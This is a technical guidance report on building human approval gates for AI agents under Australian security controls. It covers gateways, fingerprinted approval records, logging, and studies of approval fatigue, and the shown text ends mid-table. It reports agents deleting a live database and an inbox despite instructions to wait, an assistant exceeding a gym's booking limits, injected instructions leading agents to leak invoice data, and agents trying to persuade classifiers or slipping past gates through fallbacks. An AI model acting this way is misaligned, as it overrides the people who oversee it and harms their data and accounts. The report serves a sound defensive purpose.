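In the Act as adopted in 2024, this rule starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers that must comply should check the date in the amended Act.

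### Whether another AI can approve

ISM-2113 rules out approval by another AI agent for sensitive or high-impact actions. Below that level, the advisory six-agency guidance leaves room for several agents to approve a moderate-stakes action without a person. The guidance doesn't define "moderate", so an Australian organisation should check that an action falls outside ISM-2113 before letting agents approve it.

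Agreement among agents is useful mainly if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misses one altered invoice in ten, and all three must agree before a payment goes ahead. If their errors are independent, all three will miss about one altered invoice in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they run on the same model and read the same invoice, whatever fools one, such as an instruction hidden by an attacker, will probably fool the others, and the rate could stay close to one in ten.

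The agencies recognise part of this problem, warning that a single compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" and spread false information to the others. Using models from different developers and giving each agent different evidence would help. For example, one agent might read the invoice while another sees only the supplier's payment history.

It is safer to let a second agent refuse actions or send them to a person, but never approve them. The agencies similarly recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they go ahead. If the second agent misses the altered bank account, the reviewer in accounts still has to approve the payment. If it refuses a valid invoice, the supplier waits longer, so someone has to be able to review its refusals.

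### Absence, delegation and emergencies

Approvers take leave and change jobs, so each gated action needs at least one deputy approver. The deputy has to meet the same conditions as the usual approver and use her own account, because if she borrowed the approver's password, the log would name the wrong person. The six agencies recommend an expiry time and a record of grants for delegation between agents, and both also suit a deputy who is covering for three weeks.

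Under ISM-1648, organisations disable privileged access after 45 days of inactivity. A deputy who has a privileged account only for approvals may therefore find it disabled when a colleague goes on leave. The department can avoid this by having deputies handle a few requests each month, which also keeps them in practice. When an approver moves to another job, ISM-0430 calls for same-day removal of any access she no longer needs.

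The team leader shouldn't be able to delegate her approvals to an AI assistant, even if she trusts it with her calendar. If the assistant reads her email and clicks links for her, it might approve a request on her behalf.

Even in an emergency, an approver's absence doesn't justify using a "break glass" account, which has the highest privileges. ISM-1611 restricts these accounts to cases where normal authentication can't be used. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that activity on them isn't directly attributable to individuals and may not appear in the logs, which would make the action harder to trace.

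It is usually simpler for an on-call technician to disconnect a compromised server herself, using her ordinary administrator account, because ISM-2113 restricts only what AI applications do. The agent can still find the intruder and recommend what to disconnect. This doesn't work if an attack moves faster than she can, so for such attacks the authorising officer has to accept some other safeguard beforehand.

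Dual approval is harder to maintain overnight. An older version of AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require it when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. The more cautious current version has organisations consider the risk that a two-person rule creates in such cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security principles* (2026) includes a related principle, GOV-13, that security controls do not compromise human, physical or environmental safety. A department could define in advance the emergencies in which one approver is enough and have a second person review the decision the next day. This would still comply with ISM-2113, because a human would have approved the action before the agent took it.

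### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the reviewer approves the $80,000 payment and the money goes to the attacker, two official texts bear on who is accountable, though neither was written with the approver in mind. GOV-08 makes the board or executive committee accountable for human-supervised AI. Criterion AGT.1.1 of the Australian Government's addendum on agents has agencies assign a human to be accountable for an agent's behaviour, decisions and outcomes. It is a "must" criterion within best practice guidance. The DTA explains that it applies even when the agent makes decisions by itself over several steps.

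How to divide the blame fairly depends on what went wrong. If the reviewer was supposed to phone the supplier and didn't, she should answer for that. If the approval request omitted that the bank account was new, whoever designed the request and the agent's accountable owner are at fault. If her manager gave her two hundred invoices to check in a day, the manager shares the blame. If the organisation let agents pay suppliers without deciding who would supervise them, the question belongs to the board under GOV-08.

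The approver's name in the log can hide these differences, because she is the easiest person to blame. An approver who expects to be blamed for everything may start refusing good requests, while the people who designed the process have less reason to fix it. Her name also doesn't show what caused the original error. In a scenario from the six agencies, several agents jointly handle a payment, and investigators struggle to work out which one caused the mistake.

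Before the agent goes into service, the department should write down what each approver has to check. For payments, the list might be the order, the delivery and the bank account. The approver is responsible for making those checks, and the agent's accountable owner is responsible for choosing the right ones and giving the approver enough time and information to make them. With dual approval, each person needs a separate list, or both can plausibly say that checking the bank account was the other's job.

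## Building a pause the agent cannot skip

A list of checks for approvers is useless if the agent can act before anyone has completed them. ISM-2113 calls for AI applications that are "configured to" require approval, but it doesn't specify what should hold the action until someone approves it. The pause could be built into the model's instructions, the program that runs the agent, a gateway in front of the agent's tools, or the system that the action would change.

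### Why an instruction is not enforcement

The simplest option is to write "Ask the team leader before changing anyone's rights" in the help-desk agent's prompt. The model generates its next tool call from this instruction, the ticket, the results of earlier tool calls and everything else in its context. The agent will usually request approval first, but no other software checks the call against the instruction, so if the model generates the call without requesting approval, the staff directory makes the change.

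Suppose the agent follows the instruction 99.9 per cent of the time and proposes forty changes of rights a day. Over 250 working days it makes 10,000 proposals, and about ten changes go through without approval. Training the model to ask more reliably would reduce that number, but the model would still be the only thing applying the rule.

Users have reported agents that broke such instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent could write to the live database, and no software between them held the deletion for his approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation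 of development and live databases.

Existing ISM controls address that weakness even without an approval gate. ISM-0400 calls for separate development and production environments, and ISM-2143, new in September 2026, calls for credentials that applications don't share between them. An agent confined to a development database can still delete it, but users of the live system lose nothing.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, reported that an email agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. By her account, the inbox was so large that the program compressed the agent's working text to make room and lost her instruction. No check outside the model enforced that instruction, and the mail account accepted each deletion without requiring her confirmation.

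The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned about this kind of failure. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it advises considering whether compression could remove important constraints during long tasks, and repeating critical instructions if necessary. Repetition helps when an agent forgets an instruction, but not when it has the instruction and acts against it. The NCSC also advises "do not rely on prompting alone", and the six-agency guidance similarly warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

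These individual reports don't show how often agents ignore an instruction to wait. But some agents do ignore it, which is reason enough to put payments and administrator rights behind a gate the agent cannot skip.

It is still worth instructing the agent to pause, because an agent that expects a pause can finish its research first and send the approver one complete request. It may also stop in an unusual case that the gate's rules don't cover.

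### Four places for the gate

| Place | What stops the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's own compliance | The model can lose, misread or disregard it |
| Program that runs the agent | Code that intercepts the model's tool calls | The agent or its user may be able to change the settings or use another route |
| Gateway in front of the tools | A separate service that holds the tools' credentials | It protects only the tools that agents can't reach directly |
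| Target system | The directory, payment system or database itself | Many systems have no approval function, and some belong to other people |

#### The program that runs the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls this program a harness, the engineered system around one or more models that handles planning, tool use and output checking. Because the harness passes the model's tool calls to the tools, it can pause and show a confirmation box.

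A harness has the most context of any enforcement point, since it holds the ticket, the agent's plan and the earlier steps. If its approval rules are ordinary code, a prompt injection alone can't override them. However, the harness often runs on the same machine and under the same account as the agent's tools, so an agent with a command line might be able to edit the approval settings file. The user might also turn off the confirmation boxes, or a colleague might connect a different agent to the same tool.

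Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, which dates the UK advice to 20 August 2026, reports that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can be bypassed or fall short in higher-risk environments. A confirmation box in the agent framework is reasonable for a drafting assistant that can do little damage, but it is weak protection for the staff directory.

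#### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate service, on a machine the agent can't administer, that receives every tool call and controls whether it goes through. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests proxies (intermediary programs) that require manual approval for communications outside agreed boundaries. It also suggests using proxies to add credentials to requests so that the agent never sees the credentials.

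This second function makes the gateway hard to avoid. If the help-desk agent knows the directory's administrator password, it can connect to the directory without going through the gateway. The department should therefore keep that password in the gateway, block network connections from the agent's machine to the directory, and remove any old credentials from files the agent can read.

The gateway can apply one set of rules to every agent in the department, whichever company made them. But it can check only what is in the call. "Give account CT-417 administrator rights" states what will change, while "run cleanup" does not, which is another reason to replace a command line with narrow tools. A gateway that holds many powerful credentials is also an attractive target, so the department has to patch and monitor it like any other critical server.

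#### The target system

The strongest place for the pause is in the system that the action changes. If the payment system holds every new payment until somebody in accounts releases it, the pause applies whichever agent, script or employee sent the payment. Finance systems often have this function already, and using it is cheaper than building a gateway.

The staff directory may have no such function, or may apply it to every change a technician makes. A target system also may not recognise that a request came from an agent unless the agent has its own identity, as ISM-2133 recommends.

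An incident at an Australian gym shows why the target system's own rules matter. The Australian Signals Directorate recounts an ABC News report of 10 August 2026 about a customer's AI assistant that altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The Directorate does not mention an instruction to ask first, so this is not another case of an agent breaking a promise to wait. The gym had no control over its customer's agent, so its only way to prevent one customer from removing another was through its own booking system.

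For the help desk, a gateway is the best main approval gate, with the directory configured to accept an agent's changes to access rights only from the gateway. Payments can use the finance system's own approval step. The six agencies advise against relying on a single security mechanism. The directory can provide a second one, without a second approver, by checking that a request carries the gateway's digital signature.

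### The four controls around the gate

Of the ISM's agent controls, only ISM-2113 calls for a person to approve an action. ISM-2156 to ISM-2159 reduce the ways to bypass that approval and record what happened. They are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), a part of the manual that a department buying a finished product might not read. The department should ask its supplier for evidence on each of them.

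*ISM-2156*, the least-privilege control, covers functions as well as tools and permissions, which is useful because one tool can do several jobs. The help-desk agent may need a directory tool to correct phone numbers but not the tool's function for deleting accounts. If that function is removed, the agent can't use the tool to delete accounts, so no approval gate is needed for that action.

*ISM-2157* limits each tool call to what both the user and the task allow. Suppose the help-desk officer may reset passwords, change rights and read personnel files, while the agent's task authorises it to install software and change rights. The agent may then only change rights. It can't read personnel files because its task doesn't authorise that, and it can't install software because the officer isn't allowed to. Any other call should fail before it reaches an approver, who should not be able to override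 the limit by clicking "Approve".

The control assumes an "invoking user", but an agent scheduled to check for failed backups at midnight has none. The Australian Signals Directorate does not explain what to do in that case. A sensible solution is to give each scheduled job its own account with narrow permissions and treat that account as the user. Running the job under the account of whoever created the schedule would give the agent all of that person's access, possibly for years.

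Under *ISM-2158*, the application always treats external content that the agent retrieves as untrusted, even after validating and sanitising it. The application also separates this content clearly from system instructions and prevents it from changing rules such as approval requirements.

The fourth part is easy to overlook. The Directorate explains that filtering and similar measures reduce the risk but "cannot be relied upon to make retrieved content trustworthy". A department that runs every ticket through a filter to detect suspicious instructions therefore cannot treat whatever passes as safe.

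If the approval rules are in the prompt, retrieved text can override them, and no wording reliably prevents this. If they are in a gateway's configuration, which the model can't write to, text in a ticket can still lead the agent to propose administrator rights, but it can't remove the need for approval. The gateway must also not rely on the agent's claims to decide which rule applies, so it should ignore a field in the call such as "already approved" or "low risk".

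*ISM-2159* calls for central logging of all tool invocations, external requests and outputs, in enough detail for an incident investigation. It doesn't mention approvals or refusals. A vendor might log only the calls that reached a tool. If an approver refused nineteen requests before somebody approved the twentieth, that log would show only the twentieth. The department should require the gateway to log proposals and decisions too.

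The control also doesn't cover who can alter the log. The six agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs, and Turner reports that the NCSC wants logs to be immutable where possible. The gateway should therefore write the approval record and send it to a system that the agent can't reach.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the help-desk agent proposes to make the contractor an administrator on her own laptop for two hours. Its tool call contains four parameters: account CT-417, the administrator role, laptop L-2093 and a duration of two hours. In the pseudocode below, C is that call and R is the gateway's record of the request. The time limits are examples.

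```
WHEN the agent sends call C for a task:
    log C; if logging fails, refuse C and stop
    if the user or the task lacks permission for C, refuse it and stop
    find the rule for C's tool and parameters
    if the rule is "allow", execute C, log the result and stop
    if the rule is "ban" or there is no rule, refuse C and stop

    R = fixed copy of C, the task, the requester and the target's state
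    F = fingerprint of R
    mark R "waiting" for 30 minutes and notify the approvers

WHEN person P approves R, quoting fingerprint F:
    ignore the answer unless
        P has just signed in with a second factor,
        P is an approver for R and did not request it, and
        R is still "waiting" and still matches F
    log the approval and mark R "approved" for 5 minutes

WHEN R becomes "approved":
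    check permissions, time limit, fingerprint and target state again
    change R from "approved" to "used"; if that fails, stop
    obtain a credential for C alone, valid for 60 seconds
    execute C once, under R's number
    cancel the credential and log the result

IF P refuses R, a time limit passes or a later check fails:
    mark R "closed", log the reason and do not execute C
```

The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the directory and classifies it using a rule that people wrote beforehand. The rule has to cover the call's parameters as well as the tool's name. The permission check comes first so that approvers don't spend time on requests that can't succeed.

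The gateway then holds the request by saving a fixed copy. It returns the status "waiting" to the agent, which can work on another ticket. Saving a copy is better than keeping the agent paused in memory, where a restart could lose the request or send it again.

The team leader gets a notification that a request is waiting and signs in to the approval system to open it. Opening the link in the notification should never approve the request, because an email scanner or an AI assistant might open the link. The gateway checks her identity against the department's list of approvers, which the agent can't edit.

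Next, the gateway ties her decision to this exact request. The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from the whole record. If anyone changes laptop L-2093 to L-2098, the code changes and the approval no longer matches. The approval screen has to draw its details from the same fixed copy. If it showed the agent's summary instead, the team leader could approve "temporary access for one laptop" while the record contained a request for much wider access.

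A fingerprint protects only what is in the record. The record for a script should therefore include its contents as well as its name, or the agent could rewrite the file without changing the fingerprint. Similarly, the record for a payment to "supplier 88" should include the bank account that supplier 88 had at the time of review.

The gateway obtains the credential needed for the change only after approval. Under ISM-2141, short-lived credentials are preferred to long-lived ones, and the six agencies recommend "just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions". Ideally, the gateway's credential would allow only a single change to a single account. Many directories can't issue one that narrow, so the gateway may have to use a broader credential for a few seconds. In either case, the agent never holds the credential.

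An approved request could run twice if the team leader clicks twice or two copies of the gateway pick it up. To prevent this, the gateway must change the record from "approved" to "used" in a single database operation that only one attempt can complete.

A lost connection is harder to deal with. If it drops just after the gateway sends a payment, the gateway has no way to determine whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay the supplier twice. If the payment system stores request numbers, it can detect the second attempt and ignore it. Otherwise, somebody should check the ledger before anyone tries again.

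The log should let an investigator follow the request by its number, from the original call through the rule the gateway applied and the approver's decision to the result. The approval has to be recorded before execution. Otherwise, a failure between the two steps could leave a new administrator in place with no evidence of who approved her.

### Expiry, refusal and changed requests

None of the official documents discussed so far sets a limit on how long a request can wait for approval, so each organisation has to choose one for every type of gated action. With a longer limit, fewer good requests lapse, but the approver may be deciding on old information. Thirty minutes is reasonable for a help desk with a team leader on duty. A routine invoice could wait two working days, while a request to disconnect a compromised server may be pointless after five minutes.

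Approval itself should expire much sooner, because the only step left is to carry out the action. Scheduled work is an exception. If the team leader approves an 8 pm server restart at noon, the request should include the start time, and the gateway should check everything again at 8 pm, because another team may have started a payroll run on that server in the meantime.

The second check matters even if the wait is only a few minutes, because the authorisation may no longer be right by then. In the help-desk example, the officer's access might end or the contractor's contract might be cancelled while the request is pending. The six agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for each request through a central decision point.

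The table sets out how the gateway could treat the cases that the manuals leave open.

| Event | What the gateway does | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | Alerts a deputy halfway through the limit, then closes the request | A person takes over the ticket |
| The approver refuses | Closes the request | The agent may not propose the same change again for this ticket |
| The agent changes a parameter | Closes the old request and creates a new one | The agent waits for a new decision |
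| The target has changed | Closes the request, even if somebody has approved it | The agent looks up the facts again |
| The answer is unreadable or the approver can't sign in | Keeps waiting until the limit, then closes the request | The same as for no answer |
| The gateway or its log is out of service | Executes no gated actions | Staff do urgent work from their own accounts |
| Somebody stops the agent | Closes every request that is waiting or approved | Nothing resumes without a person's decision |

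In every row, the gate fails closed. Requesters will find this annoying when the approver is at lunch, and managers may press for automatic approval after an hour. That would let the agent proceed after notice alone, without anyone's approval, which the September wording of ISM-2113 no longer permits. Appointing a second deputy is a better way to reduce delays.

After a refusal, an agent still trying to install the database tool may look for another way to do it. It might request three hours of access instead of two, or membership of a group that includes administrator rights. The gateway can block a repeated request for the same account and role, but it won't detect every equivalent request. It is therefore safer to end the agent's work on the ticket after a refusal and pass the ticket to a technician. This is less convenient for the department, since the agent might have found a good alternative.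 A department could allow one alternative proposal for minor actions and none for changes of privilege.

An approver may want to correct a request without refusing it. If the team leader reduces the duration from two hours to one, the gateway should save a new record with a new fingerprint and ask her to confirm it. She has then approved what will actually happen, and the log contains both versions.

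The last row of the table is easy to forget when the gateway and the agent run on different machines. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting network access as well as stopping the AI process. The DTA's criterion AGT.3.4, a "must" criterion, requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. The switch has to reach the gateway's queue as well as the agent, because otherwise the gateway could still carry out a payment that somebody approved a minute earlier.

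Fallbacks can also let an agent bypass the gate. Under AGT.3.5, the DTA recommends fallbacks for tool calls that fail or time out. These work well for a weather service, but are risky for a tool that needs approval. If the directory tool times out while waiting for approval and the fallback is an older script with its own password, the agent can accidentally act without approval. The department should apply the same approval rule to the tool and its fallback.

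### Work that stops halfway

A pause can itself cause harm. Suppose the agent removes the old version of the contractor's database tool, then asks for administrator rights to install the new one. If it asks on a Friday afternoon and nobody answers, the gate has worked correctly, but the contractor has no database tool until Monday.

The simplest protection is for the agent to request approval for the replacement before it removes the old version, so that a refusal leaves her laptop as it was. The designers can enforce this order by making the removal tool work only when the agent already has that approval. If they left the order to the agent's judgement, the agent could skip the request, just as it could skip an instruction.

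In some tasks, the steps that need approval can't all come first. A new employee's account, for example, has to exist before anyone can add it to a group. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) recommends making actions that change a system's state interruptible, resumable and reversible. The harness or gateway can keep a list of completed steps outside the model's working text, so that when the team leader answers, the agent continues from the first unfinished step. Without the list, the agent might rely on a compressed summary of its own work and create the account again. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption as a practical failure of long-running agents.

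Before it resumes, the agent should also recheck anything that could have changed during the wait, and ask for approval again if a gated step has to change.

AGT.3.4 lists automatic rollbacks as an example of a fail-safe. For the database tool, a rollback would reinstall the old version when the request lapses. This works well if people have written and tested the rollback in advance. Letting the agent devise one is riskier, because undoing a task can itself involve gated actions, such as deleting an account or cancelling an order. The department can show the approver the rollback in the original request, so that one decision covers both outcomes. If no safe rollback exists, the agent should leave the work where it is and tell a named person what is unfinished.

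### What products provide

Few organisations will write all of this themselves. In early 2026, Liu compared coding agents, general assistants and other agent software and found their designs converging on features such as controlled writes, resumable sessions, limited tool permissions and hooks where an organisation can insert its own code. A hook that runs before each tool call is a natural place to connect an approval gateway. But Liu also found risks that model-level controls alone handle poorly, including agents that continue past explicit approval boundaries.

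Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In the November 2025 edition of its specification, the maintainers recommend that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. They acknowledge that the protocol itself can't enforce its security principles, so a department can't tell from "supports MCP" on a product sheet whether the product pauses for approval. The department should also check which edition its supplier uses, because the maintainers revise the specification regularly.

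The protocol connects a client, on the agent's side, to a server that offers the tools. A confirmation box in one client doesn't protect the server from another client without one, so for tools such as the staff directory, the department should put the approval gate at the server or in a gateway in front of it.

MCP also lets a tool's author label it as read-only or destructive, but these labels are not a reliable guide to which actions need approval. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even a label written in good faith reflects the author's view of the tool, not the department's. For example, a tool that sends email may need approval even though it destroys nothing.

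Default settings in finished products, such as the permanent command approvals in Tencent's CodeBuddy, tend to suit a single user at a keyboard. For administrator rights, a department would have to turn off remembered approvals, send requests to the team leader and prevent users from changing either setting.

If a product can't do that, the department can still use it with a gateway, provided the product lets somebody else hold the credentials. Some hosted agents connect directly to email, files and payment accounts from the vendor's servers, so their calls never cross the department's network. The department then depends on the vendor's gate or on one in the target system. If neither exists, it should not connect the agent to accounts through which it could take gated actions.

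## What the approver sees and how carefully people check

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the action. A gateway solves the timing problem by holding a request until the team leader answers, but it doesn't ensure that she answers well. Whether she has the right evidence depends on how the request describes the action, and whether she uses it depends partly on how many other requests she has read that day.

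### A poor request and a good one

The Australian Signals Directorate wants AI applications to show the proposed action, its target, the data being disclosed and the expected consequences. A poor request for the contractor's administrator rights might read:

> The help-desk agent needs permission to continue. Run update_account(CT-417, role=4, dev=L-2093, ttl=7200)? This is a routine fix for a failed installation. [Always allow] [Allow] [Refuse]

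An engineer who knows the directory could work out that role 4 is administrator and that 7200 is a number of seconds. The team leader probably can't, so she would have to rely on the agent's own sentence about a routine fix. If she pressed the first button, she would also approve every later request of the same kind.

A better request for the same action gives her the four items in words she can check. The last column shows where each line should come from.

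| Item | What the team leader sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Make this account an administrator for two hours | The saved tool call |
| Target | Account CT-417 (a contractor, supervised by the data branch), on laptop L-2093 only | The saved tool call and the staff directory |
| Data being disclosed | This change sends no data out. An administrator can read every file on the laptop. | The gateway's rule for this action |
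| Expected consequences | She could install any program, switch off security software and create accounts on the laptop. Ending her access will not undo those changes. | Text that the security team wrote in advance |
| Reason given | "The database tool won't install" (ticket from the contractor's account, not verified) | The ticket, marked as outside text |
| If you refuse or don't answer | The account stays as it is and a technician takes the ticket | The gateway's settings |

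The buttons under it are "Refuse" and "Approve", with neither selected in advance.

The last two rows go beyond what the Directorate asks for. The reason lets the team leader compare the action with the problem, and she may notice that administrator rights are a lot to give for one installation. The line about refusal shows her that the contractor will still get help, which reduces the pressure to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that vendors show whether an action is recoverable, and the line on consequences does this.

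IMDA recommends showing approvers a short, clear request that states the risk plainly, rather than long logs or raw data. A risk rating from the department's own list of actions is useful. IMDA also suggests adding a confidence score, which is more doubtful, because "98% confident" is only the agent's opinion of its own proposal and a busy approver may treat it as a reason to stop reading. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring approvers to write a justification before they approve or refuse. This slows them down, but they could soon be pasting in the same sentence every time.

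### Who writes the description

An agent can explain almost any action fluently, and some products rely on this. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, which helps users who can't read them. But if the model has mistaken a shared server for a test machine, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake. A prompt injection that changes what the agent proposes could also change how the agent describes it.

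Anthropic faced this problem when it built a classifier to decide whether to block each action by Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming to own what it was about to delete. When Anthropic left in those messages and the results of the tool calls, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic didn't run this test on people, but an agent's messages could persuade them in the same way.

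Showing a person only the command doesn't work either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31, the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the files.

The gateway should therefore supply the facts, and people should write an explanation of the consequences in advance, once for each type of gated action. The agent can add its reasons below, labelled as its own. An explanation written in advance is general, so it would not mention that a particular laptop controls the door locks. The gateway can partly make up for this by adding the target's entry from the equipment register.

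#### The data being disclosed

This is the hardest of the four items to fill in correctly, because a file's name and recipient don't show what is in it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

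To fill in the item properly, the software needs a record of where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which sources the agent used to make each file, without relying on the agent's account of its work. The approval screen can then show that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, next to the user's original restriction. In a test with 120 forbidden actions, the monitor detected 107. It did worse when its records were incomplete, as they often would be in a department with old systems. If the source of a file's contents is unknown, the request should say so rather than leave the line blank.

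### How much better information helps

Hossain and colleagues also tested what approvers do with this information. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
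|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the plausible effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen.

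The good request above resembles the fourth screen, so the department can expect it to work better than the poor one. But even with that screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and on average half the requests were bad. A team leader may go months without seeing a bad request, and has much less reason to look for one.

### How people respond to repeated requests

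Approval fatigue is the decline in care that comes from being asked to approve too often. Researchers had documented similar behaviour long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit, and a 2012 study in which few Android users noticed or understood permission screens. A more encouraging 2013 study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. Researchers were reviewing it in detail by 2010.

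#### What users of Claude Code do

The largest recent data set on approving agents' actions comes from Claude Code, which traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

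A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them. Finding out whether reviewers are checking requires showing them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how carefully people check permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

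There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some of the decline may also come from people who click quickly, since they would reach 50 prompts sooner. A team leader responsible for real accounts would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, but the study gives no reason to assume she would catch most.

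Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent acted on automatic approval. Some users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

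Users seem more likely to let agents run without manual approval as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and its public programming interface, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps.

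Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Both explanations could be true of different users. Either way, if a department lets them choose, many users will move from approving each step (human in the loop) to intervening only when needed (human on the loop), so they shouldn't control the setting for gated actions.

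#### Experiments with other people and tasks

Programmers answering prompts about shell commands are an unusual group. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

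| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules beforehand to allow, ask or never allow | 10.9 | about 40% |

People who were asked to approve each action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They were still selective, as 30 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport but only 12 let it read private messages. Some approvals were probably matters of taste, since a traveller may be glad of insurance she didn't ask for. An official has less freedom because she is supposed to apply the department's rules, not her own preferences.

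Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment. In the second group, the model passed only ten prompts to people, including all seven excess actions, and people still approved 46 per cent of those actions. However, 18 short prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. Participants in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported high levels of control.

People can miss problems even when they read an agent's work closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those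 where they missed it. An approver's confidence in her own review is therefore weak evidence that she checked properly.

It is unclear how much expertise helps. More skilled programmers caught more of the hidden errors, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers, but these groups had only six and seven people. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for specialists among 303 people working with agents that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong after a single notice at the start, compared with 20 per cent with a constant reminder and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted their work. These people weren't approving individual actions, so the rates don't apply directly to approval gates, but an interrupting alert seems to work better than a constant reminder.

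### The arithmetic of review

An organisation can calculate beforehand whether its approvers will have time to read what they approve. Suppose a large department has 200 agents that each make 300 tool calls a day, a total of 60,000. If it requires approval for 2 per cent of them, its staff receive 1,200 requests a day. At 90 seconds each, those take 30 hours to review. If it requires approval for 0.2 per cent, its staff receive 120 requests a day, which take 3 hours. These inputs are invented, and a department would need to replace them with its own.

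The time per request matters as much as the number of requests. The next table adds two times per request. One is the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen. The other is 20 minutes for the reviewer in accounts who phones the supplier, which is another invented figure.

| Time per request | 1,200 requests a day | 120 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
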